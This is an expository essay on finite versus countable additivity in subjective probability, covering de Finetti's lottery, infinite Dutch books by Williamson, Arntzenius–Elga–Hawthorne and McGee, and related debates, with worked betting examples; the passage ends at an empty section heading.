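# Dutch books over infinitely many outcomes: finite versus countable additivity in subjective probability

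## De Finetti's coherence and the lottery over all the natural numbers

Subjective probability is the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. On this view, two people may disagree about the chance of rain without either making a mistake. Most defenders of the view hold, however, that one person's degrees of belief must fit together, which requires them to obey the rules of the probability calculus. One of these rules, additivity, says that if two events are mutually exclusive, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Applying the rule repeatedly extends it to any finite number of mutually exclusive events, and this is called finite additivity. Countable additivity is the same rule for an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events. Most mathematicians since the 1930s have taken countable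 additivity as an axiom, but the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985), one of the founders of the subjective view, did not.

De Finetti defended finite additivity with an argument about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable given a person's degrees of belief but together lose the person money whatever happens. Anyone who violates finite additivity is open to a Dutch book of three bets. Philosophers and mathematicians still dispute whether a similar argument supports countable additivity, and their usual test case is a lottery with one ticket for every natural number.

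### Betting quotients and the finite Dutch book

De Finetti measured degrees of belief by prices. An agent's betting quotient on an event is the price, as a fraction of the stake, at which the agent regards a bet on the event as fair, whether buying or selling. An agent with a quotient of 0.3 will buy or sell, for 30 dollars, a bet that returns 100 dollars if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. With quotient q and stake s, the agent's net gain is s(1 − q) if the event occurs and −qs if it does not. A negative s means that the agent sells.

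In a 1931 passage translated in Maggis (2023), *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, de Finetti concedes that the terms of a single bet may reflect a love or fear of risk more than any degree of confidence. He therefore imagines a bookmaker who must accept every bet on the listed events, in either direction, on the same terms. Such a bookmaker has no motive to inflate a price, since the next customer may want to sell at that price.

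Now let A be the event that one horse wins a race and B the event that another horse wins the same race, with ties ruled out. The agent's betting quotients are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for "A or B". By additivity, the last should be 0.5. An opponent buys bets on A and B from the agent and sells the agent a bet on "A or B", each with a stake of 100 dollars. The agent's results, in dollars, are as follows.

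| The agent's bet | A occurs | B occurs | Neither occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a bet on A for 30 | −70 | +30 | +30 |
| Sells a bet on B for 20 | +20 | −80 | +20 |
| Buys a bet on "A or B" for 60 | +40 | +40 | −60 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If the quotient on "A or B" had been too low, say 0.4, the opponent would have reversed all three bets and the agent would again have lost 10 dollars in every case, so only 0.5 is safe. The argument needs the package assumption, that bets acceptable one by one are acceptable together. De Finetti knew that this is not strictly true of people who dislike risk. Howson (2024) explains in *Beyond finite additivity* that de Finetti thought it a good enough approximation when the sums are small and there are at most three bets.

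De Finetti called an agent coherent who is not open to a book of this kind. The exact condition runs as follows. Take any finite number of events E_1, …, E_n that the agent has priced, with quotients q_1, …, q_n, and any stakes s_1, …, s_n, positive or negative. Let I_i be 1 if E_i occurs and 0 if it does not. The agent's total result is

s_1(I_1 − q_1) + s_2(I_2 − q_2) + … + s_n(I_n − q_n).

The quotients are coherent if, for every such choice of events and stakes, the best total over all possible outcomes is at least 0. With finitely many events, the total can take only finitely many values, so a best one always exists. The condition is weak in a way that will matter for the lottery, because it allows a set of bets on which the agent can lose but never win, as long as the agent breaks even in some outcome.

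De Finetti then proved which quotients are coherent on an algebra of events, a collection that contains the certain event, the negation of each of its members, and the disjunction of any two. According to Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, quotients on an algebra are coherent if and only if none is negative, the certain event has quotient 1, and finite additivity holds.

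One half of the proof gives a Dutch book for each way of breaking the rules. The three bets above deal with additivity. An agent with a quotient of 0.9 on the certain event would sell for 90 dollars a bet that is sure to cost the agent 100. An agent with a negative quotient would pay someone to take a bet that may then cost the agent more. The other half shows that no Dutch book is possible if the quotients obey all three rules. Each bet then has an expected gain of 0 by the agent's own probabilities, and so do finitely many bets together, because their expected gain is the sum of the individual expected gains. Bets that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, so no finite set of these bets can do so.

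The theorem does not mention countable additivity. De Finetti could therefore conclude that a function need not be countably additive to count as a probability, but this conclusion depends on his stipulation that coherence involves only finitely many bets at a time. Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, defends the stipulation by arguing that the gain from infinitely many bets has no clear meaning without extra conditions.

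### A lottery with no favoured ticket

In a de Finetti lottery, someone draws one natural number and the agent judges every number equally likely, so the agent must have the same betting quotient on every ticket. Suppose it is 0.001. An opponent can sell the agent bets on 1,001 tickets with a stake of 1 dollar each. The agent pays 1.001 dollars and gets back at most 1 dollar, since at most one of these tickets wins. Any other positive quotient q fails in the same way once the number of bets exceeds 1/q. Coherence also rules out negative quotients, so the quotient must be 0.

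Yet some number is certain to come up, so the event "ticket 1 or ticket 2 or ticket 3 …" has probability 1. Countable additivity would make this probability equal to the sum 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0. Equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity, so no countably additive probability gives every ticket the same probability.

A quotient of 0 means that the agent would give away a bet on any ticket. No finite number of these bets makes a loss certain. If the agent gives away bets on a million tickets, infinitely many others remain, and the agent breaks even if one of those wins. Only a book with a bet on every ticket would guarantee a loss. De Finetti knew of this infinite book but did not count it against coherence.

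An opponent might also propose bets on sets of tickets, such as the even numbers, the numbers above a thousand, or the perfect squares. To show that the agent can price all of these bets coherently, we start with finite lotteries. For each n, P_n is the uniform distribution on the numbers 1 to n, so P_n of a set is the share of those n numbers that belong to it. If this share converges as n grows, we take its limit as the probability of the set. A single number has share 1/n once n is large enough, and this tends to 0. The share of even numbers tends to 1/2, that of the multiples of 7 to 1/7, and that of the squares to 0. The set of all natural numbers has share 1 for every n.

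These limits are coherent because each P_n is. Suppose some finite set of bets at the limiting quotients lost at least 1 dollar in every outcome. For large enough n, the quotients of P_n are so close to the limits that the same bets at P_n's quotients would still lose at least 50 cents in every outcome. This is impossible, because P_n is an ordinary probability and no finite Dutch book can be made against it.

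For some sets, such as the numbers that begin with the digit 1, the share never settles. It is one in nine among the numbers from 1 to 99, more than half among those from 1 to 199, and it keeps rising and falling as the range grows. Such sets can still be given coherent quotients, because de Finetti proved that coherent quotients on any collection of events extend to coherent quotients on any larger collection. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them, so it shows that an extension to all sets of natural numbers exists but does not specify one. In such an extension, the quotient for the numbers that begin with 1 can be any value from 1/9 to 5/9.

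Even the value 1/2 for the even numbers does not follow from treating the tickets alike. Suppose someone lists the numbers with two odd numbers before each even one: 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on. Limits of shares along this list also give 0 to every single ticket, but they give 1/3 to the even numbers. "Equally likely" can thus mean more than one thing. Bingham (2010), in *Finite Additivity Versus Countable Additivity*, reports a result of Schirokauer and Kadane that compares three stronger meanings. The first requires the probability to agree with every limiting share in the usual order. The second requires the probability of a set to stay the same when all its members move up by one. The third requires each class of remainders after division by m to have probability 1/m. The first condition implies the second, and the second implies the third, but neither implication holds in reverse.

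### Why de Finetti allowed the uniform belief

Coherence, on this definition, permits the uniform belief, and de Finetti wanted it to. Nobody objects to equal probabilities on the tickets of a finite lottery, or to a uniform distribution over the points of an interval, where each point has probability 0 and yet one of them is sure to come up. He thought it would be odd if the lottery over the natural numbers, which is larger than the first and smaller than the second, were the only one an agent could not regard as fair.

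De Finetti objected mainly to what countable additivity forces an agent to believe. If the probabilities of the tickets add up to 1, then for any number below 1, some finite set of tickets has a total probability greater than that number. This is true even when the probability is spread thinly. Suppose ticket i has probability 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the values begin 1/2, 1/6, 1/12. The first 99 tickets then have 99 per cent of the total probability, and the infinitely many others share the remaining 1 per cent. An agent who has no idea which number will come up must still be almost certain that it lies in some particular finite set. De Finetti found it strange, in a passage that Howson quotes, that a formal axiom should impose such constraints "instead of being neutral with respect to the evaluations".

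A critic could reply that finite additivity is also a formal rule that forbids some opinions, such as probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 in the horse race. De Finetti would have answered that he could show these opinions are faulty, because three bets based on them guarantee a loss. The complaint about bias is therefore convincing only if there is no equally good demonstration for the infinite case, and the complaint alone doesn't prove that there is none.

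De Finetti claimed that a uniform belief over the natural numbers is permitted, not that it is required. An agent who gives ticket i the probability 1/(i(i + 1)) is also coherent, and so is one who expects a low number because the machine has only a small display. Bingham's summary of de Finetti's view, that probability "should be finitely additive but not countably additive", is easy to misread on this point. Howson explains more carefully that de Finetti rejected countable additivity only as a rule for all cases and accepted it where he found it useful. Claiming only that the uniform belief is permitted is easier to defend, because a critic must show that the belief is irrational for everybody, not just that it would be strange in most actual lotteries.

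### The dispute with Fréchet

De Finetti came to this position through his work in 1929 on quantities that change at random over time. He had obtained the distribution of an integral of such a quantity as the limit of the distributions of approximating sums. Regazzini recounts that in the second half of that year de Finetti began to doubt whether anything in the meaning of probability justified taking this limit. De Finetti's first paper on the question, *Sui passaggi al limite nel calcolo delle probabilità* ("On limit processes in the calculus of probability"), appeared in 1930.

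One example in it concerns the strong law of large numbers, by which the proportion of heads in endless tosses of a fair coin tends to 1/2 with probability 1. The example builds a sequence by drawing a number n in a de Finetti lottery, recording n − 1 tosses of a fair coin (1 for heads, 0 for tails), and then writing a 1 followed by endless 0s. Since every finite set of numbers has probability 0 in the lottery, n exceeds any given number with probability 1. Every finite stretch of the sequence therefore has exactly the probabilities of fair tosses. But every sequence produced this way ends in an unbroken run of 0s, so its long-run proportion of 1s is 0. Without countable additivity, one can still conclude that, from some point on, the proportion very probably stays close to 1/2 over any given finite number of further tosses.

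The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet objected, and he and de Finetti exchanged two pairs of short open letters in July and November 1930. Fréchet agreed that countable additivity does not follow from finite additivity. He proposed adopting it by definition, as the founders of the modern theory of length and area had done, and saying that the events in de Finetti's examples have no determinate probability. De Finetti answered that probability already has a meaning, as weight does, and "we cannot force a pair of scales to work according to our definition". For him, it was a real question whether we may treat it as practically impossible that any of infinitely many exclusive events occurs when each has probability 0, and anyone who answers yes must prove it.

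Denying some events a probability would not help either. De Finetti placed the lottery tickets at the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and divided the interval from 0 to 1 into the pieces (1/2, 1], (1/3, 1/2], and so on. Each piece contains one ticket and has probability 0, but their union has probability 1. Fréchet himself used intervals as his typical example of events that do have a probability.

In November Fréchet tried to supply the missing proof from frequencies. He argued that the relative frequencies of the possible outcomes in any series of trials add up to 1, so the probabilities they measure should too. De Finetti replied that the limit of a sum of infinitely many terms need not equal the sum of their limits, and that in general it follows only that the probabilities add up to at most 1. He also described repeated draws in which the agent is practically sure never to see the same number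 twice. After n draws, n different numbers each have a frequency of 1/n. These frequencies add up to 1 at every stage, but the frequency of each number tends to 0. Fréchet's argument works only for someone who already expects the frequencies to settle on values that add up to 1, and an agent who regards the lottery as fair does not expect that.

Fréchet also suggested that the tickets might have infinitely small probabilities instead of 0. De Finetti did not object to such numbers, but he did not see how they would help, since any finite number of them still has an infinitely small sum, and taking limits of such sums never gives 1.

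De Finetti had earlier stated that the path of a particle in Brownian motion, the standard model of random movement, almost certainly has no definite direction at any moment. Without countable additivity, he could assert only a weaker version. He told Fréchet that he would be very happy if someone gave him a good reason to think otherwise.

In 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov published the axioms of probability that became standard. One of them says that if each event in an infinite sequence includes the next, and no outcome belongs to them all, their probabilities must tend to 0. Given the other axioms, this is equivalent to countable additivity. The lottery violates it, because the events "the number exceeds 1", "the number exceeds 2" and so on have no outcome in common and all have probability 1. Kolmogorov wrote that observable processes yield only finite systems of events, that infinite systems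 are idealised models, and that he arbitrarily limited himself to models that satisfy the axiom because researchers had found it expedient. He did not claim to have proved the axiom from the meaning of probability. Expedience is a good reason for a mathematician to work with such models, but it gives an agent who thinks all the tickets equally likely no reason to change that opinion.

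## The infinite Dutch book for countable additivity

A guaranteed loss would give the agent a reason to accept countable additivity, and in the lottery, one bet on every ticket is enough to guarantee a loss. De Finetti set this infinite book aside, but Ernest Adams (1962), in *On Rational Betting Systems*, let an agent face infinitely many bets at once, provided that the gains and losses have a well-defined total. Stern and Kadane (2013) report in *Coherence of countably many bets* that, under this rule, only countably additive betting quotients can protect the agent from a sure loss.

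In the lottery, for example, the agent's quotient on the event that a given ticket loses is 1, so the agent will pay 1 dollar for a bet that returns 1 dollar if that ticket loses. An agent who buys this bet on every ticket breaks even on the losing tickets and loses 1 dollar on the winning one. Some later works date Adams's paper to 1964, but Geodesic's online table of contents for *Archiv für mathematische Logik und Grundlagenforschung* (1962) lists both of its parts in the 1962 volume. *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha, 2004) traces arguments of this kind back further, to Richard Jeffrey in 1957.

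### Williamson's proof

The philosopher Jon Williamson gave the argument its best-known form in *Countable Additivity and Subjective Probability* (1999). Suppose that exactly one of the outcomes 1, 2, 3, … must occur and that the agent has quotient q_i on outcome i. An opponent chooses the stakes s_i. The agent pays q_i s_i for each bet and collects the stake on the one outcome that occurs. If this is outcome k, the agent's net gain is

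s_k − (q_1 s_1 + q_2 s_2 + q_3 s_3 + …).

Williamson's one condition on the stakes is that the absolute values of the amounts q_i s_i have a finite sum, so only a finite amount of money changes hands when the two parties make the bets. Otherwise the agent might both pay out and take in an infinite amount, and the difference would have no definite value.

Given this condition, the agent is safe from a sure loss exactly when no quotient is negative and the quotients add up to 1. De Finetti's finite books already rule out negative quotients and quotients that add up to more than 1, because if the total exceeds 1, so does the sum of some finite number of them.

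If the quotients add up to less than 1, the agent sells a bet with stake 1 on each outcome, so every s_i is −1. The agent takes in q_1 + q_2 + … and pays out 1 whichever outcome occurs, so it loses 1 minus the sum of the quotients.

It remains to show that no book exists when the quotients add up to exactly 1. Let T be the total price q_1 s_1 + q_2 s_2 + …, which is finite by Williamson's condition. The net gain in outcome k is s_k − T, and the average of these gains, weighted by the quotients, is

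q_1(s_1 − T) + q_2(s_2 − T) + … = T − T(q_1 + q_2 + …) = T − T = 0.

Bets at the agent's own prices have an expected gain of 0. If every net gain were negative, the expected gain would be negative too, because no quotient is negative and at least one is positive. So in at least one outcome the agent does not lose. De Finetti's proof for finitely many bets also used the fact that the expected gain is 0.

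The argument also covers exclusive events A_1, A_2, … that do not exhaust the possibilities. Let A be the event that one of them occurs, and suppose the agent's quotient on A is greater than the sum of the quotients on the A_i. In Lopez-Wild's version, given in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, the agent buys a bet on A and sells a bet on each A_i, all with stake 1. If A occurs, exactly one of the A_i occurs and the two payouts cancel. If A does not occur, no bet pays out. Either way, the agent loses the difference between the price of the bet on A and the total price of the bets on the A_i.

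### Two infinite books

Suppose an agent's quotients for tickets 1, 2, 3, … are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and so on. Someone might have these quotients if they thought a fair coin decided between a de Finetti lottery and a draw in which ticket i has probability 1/2^i. The probability of ticket 1 is then half of 0 plus half of 1/2. The agent sells a 1-dollar bet on every ticket and takes in 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.50 dollars. Whichever ticket wins, the agent pays out 1 dollar and so loses 0.50 dollars. If the opponent had bought only finitely many of these bets, the agent could still have made a profit, because one of the other tickets might have won.

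In the pure de Finetti lottery the quotients are all 0, so the agent has to give the bets away, which nobody has an obvious motive to do. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a Dutch book without this weakness. God is about to choose one of infinitely many planets, and the archangel Gabriel, who knows that God is fair, thinks each planet equally likely. Satan numbers the planets and offers Gabriel a bet on each. On bet n, Gabriel pays 2 dollars if God chooses planet n and receives 1/2^n dollars otherwise.

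Gabriel has a positive expected gain on every one of these bets, so he accepts them all. If God chooses planet k, Gabriel loses 2 dollars on bet k and wins 1 − 1/2^k dollars on the others combined. His net loss is 1 + 1/2^k dollars, which is 1.50 for planet 1, 1.25 for planet 2, and more than 1 for every planet. Fréchet's infinitely small probabilities would not prevent this loss, because Gabriel already gives each planet an infinitesimal chance, and any fixed gain, however small, outweighs an infinitesimal chance of losing 2 dollars.

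### From fair prices to strictly favourable ones

Whether the agent gives bets away or sells them at a small profit matters for the whole argument. In *Why Countable Additivity?*, Kenny Easwaran points out that Williamson's proof doesn't require the outcomes to form a sequence. Under a uniform distribution over the points of the interval from 0 to 1, each point has quotient 0, so at exactly fair prices the agent will give away a 1-dollar bet on every point. No money changes hands at the start, which satisfies Williamson's condition, and afterwards the agent owes 1 dollar on whichever point comes up.

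At fair prices, then, the proof establishes full additivity. This would allow only distributions in which at most countably many outcomes have positive probability and those probabilities add up to 1. It would rule out every continuous distribution, including the uniform distribution on an interval and the bell curve. Hardly anyone accepts that, so a follower of de Finetti can say that the proof has gone wrong somewhere and that stopping at countable additivity is arbitrary.

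Easwaran answers with a change that Brian Skyrms suggested in 1992. An agent who regards a price as exactly fair is indifferent to the bet and has no reason to take it. If the quotient on a ticket is 0, giving away a bet on that ticket can only cost the agent money. Skyrms therefore assumes only that the agent accepts bets at prices strictly better than fair, by however small a margin.

De Finetti's finite books still guarantee a loss for the agent after this change. In the horse race with quotients of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, the agent was certain to lose 10 dollars on three bets. The opponent can add a bonus of 3 dollars to each bet and still be certain of winning 1 dollar.

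Infinite books against violations of countable additivity also still work when the opponent adds a bonus to each bet, because infinitely many bonuses can have a small sum. Let d be the amount by which the sum of the quotients falls short of 1. The opponent adds d/3 to the first bet, d/9 to the second, d/27 to the third, and so on. The bonuses add up to d/2, so the agent still loses d/2. In the de Finetti lottery d is 1, and the agent sells the bets for 1/3, 1/9, 1/27, … of a dollar, takes in 50 cents in all, and pays out 1 dollar.

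The same device fails for the points of an interval, because uncountably many positive numbers always have an infinite sum. Every bonus is larger than 1/n dollars for some whole number n. If only finitely many bonuses were larger than 1/n for each n, one could list all the bonuses in a sequence, which is impossible because there are uncountably many. So for some n, infinitely many bonuses are larger than 1/n dollars, and the opponent would have to pay an infinite sum. An opponent with finite money can pay bonuses on at most countably many points, and if the winning point is not among them, the agent keeps the bonuses.

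Easwaran proves in general that no book of this kind exists on an uncountable set of outcomes if the quotients are nonnegative and add up to less than 1. Let S be the total the agent pays, minus the bonuses. The agent loses in every outcome only if every stake is smaller than S. Some outcomes carry no bet, so their stake is 0 and S must be positive. But S is at most the sum of the terms q_i s_i, and since every s_i is below S, this sum is at most S times the sum of the quotients. The quotients add up to less than 1, so S would have to be smaller than itself.

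Skyrms's requirement thus gives a principled reason to stop at countable additivity, because agents have a motive to accept bets that favour them but none to accept bets that are merely fair. However, the result holds only for ordinary bets. A called-off bet on A given B is cancelled, and the money returned, if B is false. If the opponent offers one such bet conditional on each cell of an uncountable partition, only one is ever in force, so the agent collects only one bonus. Arntzenius and colleagues construct such a book, with every bet strictly favourable, against an agent whose beliefs about where a dart will land on a board are even roughly smooth. These beliefs can be countably additive, so allowing called-off bets again extends the argument beyond countable additivity.

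### Whether the lottery or the axiom should give way

Williamson holds that the prospect of a sure loss overrides the judgement that all tickets are equally likely. In his view, an agent who knows nothing about the draw need not have uniform betting quotients, and even an arbitrary skewed distribution is better than one that guarantees a loss. De Finetti could have agreed that uniformity is not required, because he claimed only that it is permitted, so Williamson's case depends entirely on the sure loss. A skewed distribution also carries risk, since an agent who has one will pay almost the full stake for a bet on some finite set of tickets without any evidence that the winner is among them.

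Other critics attack the lottery more directly. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach argued in 1993 that any actual process for selecting a whole number would favour smaller numbers. Williamson replied that this concerns physical chances, whereas the dispute is about degrees of belief. Bartha supports the reply with an example of two coins that look alike, one with a 0.9 chance of heads and the other a 0.9 chance of tails. Someone who picks one at random should have a degree of belief of 0.5 in heads, although neither coin is fair. Likewise, for every mechanism that favours ticket 3 over ticket 8, there is another that favours 8 over 3 to the same extent, and an agent who cannot tell which is in use may treat the tickets alike. A critic can still refuse to weight the mechanisms equally, so Bartha concludes that neither side wins this part of the dispute.

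Easwaran argues against the de Finetti lottery without using bets. He compares it with a draw in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and ticket n wins if this happens on toss n. Ticket n has probability 1/2^n in the coin draw and 0 in the lottery. Every ticket holder would thus have a better chance of winning in the coin draw, although both draws have the same tickets and exactly one winner. Easwaran finds this absurd and concludes that the uniform assignment is not a probability. As with Skyrms's prices, the argument does not extend beyond countable additivity, because raising the probability of each of uncountably many outcomes would push the total above 1.

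The comparison will not surprise a defender of the lottery. In a finite lottery the tickets' probabilities have a fixed sum, so if one rises, another must fall. The defender denies that the probabilities of infinitely many tickets must add up to 1, and has already accepted that they add up to 0 in one draw and 1 in the other. Easwaran's principle makes this denial look stranger, but someone who rejects countable additivity has little independent reason to accept the principle.

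Howson and Urbach (1993) used the infinite Dutch book to argue for countable additivity, but Howson later changed sides. In *De Finetti, Countable Additivity, Consistency and Coherence* (2008), Howson defended de Finetti's view of what a consistency condition may demand, which treats coherence as a kind of logical consistency. Logic rules out inconsistent combinations of opinions but leaves people free to choose among the consistent ones. Countable additivity goes further by forbidding people to regard the tickets as equally likely, which looks like an opinion about the lottery rather than a contradiction. In *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, Howson (2014) calls it ironical that the main argument against de Finetti relies on de Finetti's own criterion of coherence.

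A result of Stern and Kadane gives this view some support. In logic, anyone with a consistent set of opinions can extend it to every further question without giving any up. De Finetti proved that coherent prices can be extended in the same way if only finitely many bets are combined, but this can fail once infinite combinations are allowed. For example, suppose an agent prices bets on where a point between 0 and 1 will fall. The price is 1/2 + 0.1 for the interval from 0 to 1/2, 1/3 + 0.1 for the interval from 0 to 1/3, and so on. Stern and Kadane prove that no infinite book on these intervals alone guarantees a loss if only a finite amount of money changes hands.

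Now the agent must also price the gaps, such as the stretch from 1/3 to 1/2. Finite additivity fixes these prices at 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which add up to 1/2. Together the gaps make up the interval from 0 to 1/2, and the agent pays 0.60 for a bet on that interval. An opponent can sell the agent this bet, buy bets on all the gaps for 0.50, and keep 0.10 for certain.

A defender of countable additivity can answer that the first prices were already faulty and the questions about the gaps only exposed the fault. But the first prices did not lead to a sure loss, so the defender must explain what else was wrong with them. This makes infinite coherence look less like logical consistency. It does not show, however, that the agent with the uniform belief may ignore the sure loss, and Howson's position still needs a reason for excluding infinite books.

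### Bartha's relative betting quotients

Bartha tries to keep both the equally likely tickets and the Dutch book argument. As de Finetti showed, any positive betting quotient on a single ticket is too large. Bartha considers 0 too small, since a bet at that price costs nothing and might pay off. He concludes that the agent should have no quotient on a single ticket. Countable additivity then doesn't apply, so the agent doesn't violate it.

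The agent can still compare tickets. A relative betting quotient of B to A is a number k such that the agent regards the following bet as fair for every stake s: the agent receives ks if only A occurs, pays s if only B occurs, and receives (k − 1)s if both occur, with no payment if neither occurs. If A and B have ordinary quotients p and q, with p above 0, then k is q/p. But the definition does not use p or q, so k can exist even when they do not. For any two tickets, k is 1, so the agent will accept an even bet between them.

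Bartha shows that relative quotients obey close analogues of the usual rules, including finite additivity. Compared with ticket 1 winning, the event that ticket 2 or ticket 3 wins has a relative quotient of 2, but the event that some ticket wins has no relative quotient, because infinitely many 1s have no finite sum. Larger sets of tickets can still have ordinary quotients, such as 1/2 for the even-numbered tickets.

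These larger values depend on the order of the tickets. If every relabelling left probabilities unchanged, the odd numbers could be matched one to one with 1, 5, 9, … and also with 3, 7, 11, …. Each of these sets would then be as probable as the odd numbers, but together they make up the odd numbers, so the odd numbers would be twice as probable as themselves. Bartha therefore allows only relabellings that shift all the numbers by a fixed amount, rearrange finitely many of them, or combine the two, and proves that these never lead to such a contradiction.

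Satan can still make an infinite book against equal relative quotients by changing his bets. On bet 1, Gabriel pays 2 dollars if God chooses planet 1 and receives 50 cents if God chooses one of the next 4 planets. On bet 2, Gabriel pays 2 dollars for planet 2 and receives 25 cents for any of the next 8. On bet n, Gabriel pays 2 dollars for planet n and receives 1/2^n dollars for any of the next 2^(n+1). Each bet is called off if God chooses any other planet.

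Each bet compares one planet with a finite number of others and is exactly fair if any two planets are equally likely. In bet 1, for example, Gabriel wins 50 cents if God chooses any of 4 planets and loses 2 dollars if God chooses 1 other planet. Adding one more planet to the winning side of each bet makes it strictly favourable. Gabriel can accept all these bets without putting a price on any single planet. But whichever planet God chooses, Gabriel pays 2 dollars on one bet and receives less than 1 dollar from all the others together, for a net loss of more than 1 dollar.

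Relative quotients therefore reconcile the equal tickets with the axiom of countable additivity, but the agent is still exposed to the sure loss that was supposed to justify the axiom. Bartha could exclude the new book by allowing only finitely many bets at a time. That was de Finetti's own rule, which would have let the agent keep a quotient of 0 on every ticket.

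## When infinitely many bets can be combined

De Finetti's case for counting only finitely many bets depends on how far the package assumption extends. He accepted it for a few small bets, but the infinite book applies it to infinitely many. According to Howson, de Finetti therefore held that the infinite book begs the question by taking that extension for granted.

The lottery shows the circularity. If an agent buys a bet on every ticket, each paying 1 dollar if its ticket wins, the bets together always return 1 dollar, so the agent values the package at 1 dollar. Under the package assumption, the package is also worth the sum of the prices of the single bets. Applying this assumption to infinitely many tickets therefore requires the betting quotients on the tickets to add up to 1, which is countable additivity.

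A defender of the infinite book can reply that the finite argument is circular in the same way. If A and B are mutually exclusive, a bet on A and a bet on B together pay exactly what a bet on "A or B" pays, so the package assumption for two bets already amounts to finite additivity. De Finetti thus needs an independent reason to treat infinite packages differently. Howson notes that some other defences of the probability axioms also establish only finite additivity. Leonard Savage's theory, which derives probabilities from preferences among acts, yields countable additivity only with a separate continuity assumption.

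### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues give such a reason in a story without probabilities. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She cares most about staying in the Garden, and next about eating as much apple as possible.

Satan advises Eve to think about one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, adding piece 1 gives her more apple and she can still stay in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and may as well have piece 1 too. Either way, she does better to take piece 1, and the same holds for every other piece. Eve follows this reasoning, takes them all, and has to leave the Garden.

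The same reasoning would be sound if there were finitely many pieces. At least one option would then be best, and any best option would include every piece that Eve is better off taking whatever else she does, since adding a missing one would improve it. With infinitely many pieces, Eve has no best option. She can improve on any finite set by adding another piece, but taking all of them is worse than taking none.

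Gabriel, who accepted Satan's bets on the planets, is in a similar position. Ignoring infinitesimals, the first n bets have an expected gain of 1 − 1/2^n dollars, so each further bet raises his expected gain. But accepting every bet costs him more than 1 dollar. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that he does well to accept any finite number of bets, the more the better, and that approving of each bet does not commit him to approving of all of them together.

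This advice is harder to follow if the offers come one after another, faster and faster, so that all of them arrive within an hour. Eve might resolve to take the first million pieces and stop, but when the next piece arrives she has the same reason to take it as before. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she will rationally take every piece if she cannot bind herself and is sure that her present choice does not influence her later ones. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each giving good advice about a single piece. In their view, Eve suffers because she cannot commit herself to a plan, not because she is irrational. They answer the objection that her whole series of choices is irrational by arguing that people make decisions one at a time and that a rule about whole series would give nobody a motive at any particular moment.

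The penalty for taking infinitely many pieces of the apple is not part of the value of any single piece, whereas the agent's loss in the lottery is the sum of the gains and losses on the single bets. The story refutes the general inference from "each is worth taking" to "all are worth taking together", but a defender of countable additivity can still maintain that the inference holds when the payoffs add up.

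### McGee's book against a countably additive agent

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee published an infinite Dutch book against an agent with countably additive degrees of belief, in which the payoffs have a finite total. Arntzenius and colleagues present a version in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. On bet 1, the agent gains 3 dollars if the first tails comes on toss 1 and loses 1 dollar if tails never comes. On bet 2, the agent gains 9 dollars if the first tails comes on toss 2 and loses 4 dollars if it comes on toss 1. On bet 3, the agent gains 21 dollars if it comes on toss 3 and loses 10 dollars if it comes on toss 2. Each bet is off in all other cases. Each gain is twice the previous gain plus 3 dollars, and each loss is twice the previous loss plus 2 dollars.

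An endless run of heads has probability 0, so bet 1 has an expected gain of 1.50 dollars. On every later bet, losing is twice as likely as winning, but the gain is more than twice the loss. The expected gain is 9/4 − 4/2 = 0.25 dollars on bet 2 and 21/8 − 10/4 = 0.125 dollars on bet 3, and it halves with each bet after that. The expected gains on all the bets add up to 2 dollars.

Yet the agent who accepts every bet is certain to lose 1 dollar. If the first tails comes on toss 3, for example, the agent gains 21 dollars on bet 3, loses 22 on bet 4, and has no other bet in force. If tails never comes, the agent loses 1 dollar on bet 1.

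The following table gives each payoff multiplied by its probability.

| | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | Later | Total for the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | … | +1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −2 | +2.25 | 0 | … | +0.25 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −2.5 | +2.625 | … | +0.125 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −2.75 | … | +0.0625 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Total for the outcome | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | … | |

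The totals for the bets add up to 2, but the totals for the outcomes add up to −1. The order of addition makes no difference with finitely many numbers, but with infinitely many it can change the result unless their absolute values have a finite sum. Here the entries approach 3 and −3, so their absolute values add up to infinity.

After n bets, the agent's expected gain is 2 − 1/2^n dollars. It is positive because the agent would win 3 × 2^n − 3 dollars if the first tails came on toss n. The next bet replaces this prize with one about twice as large and half as likely. In the infinite package, every bet is followed by another, so no prize remains.

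McGee concluded that when an agent faces infinitely many bets and has no upper limit on utility, "no rational plan of action is available". Arntzenius and colleagues are less pessimistic. They rank accepting any finite set of these bets above accepting none, and accepting none above accepting all. Some infinite sets, such as the odd-numbered bets, have no place in this ranking because the sum that would give their expected gain does not converge.

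It is surely rational to believe that a coin is fair, but this belief exposes the agent to a sure loss from infinitely many bets. Pettigrew (2020) therefore concludes in *Dutch Book Arguments* that "being countably exploitable is no marker of irrationality" (quoted in Lopez-Wild).

The table suggests that McGee's book has a defect that the lottery book lacks, which would make this inference unjustified. To build bet n out of ordinary bets at fair prices, the agent would have to buy almost 3 dollars' worth of bets on toss n and sell almost 3 dollars' worth on toss n − 1. Across all the bets, an infinite amount of money would change hands, which Williamson's condition forbids. In the lottery book, no money changes hands until one bet pays out 1 dollar.

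### Five rules for combining bets

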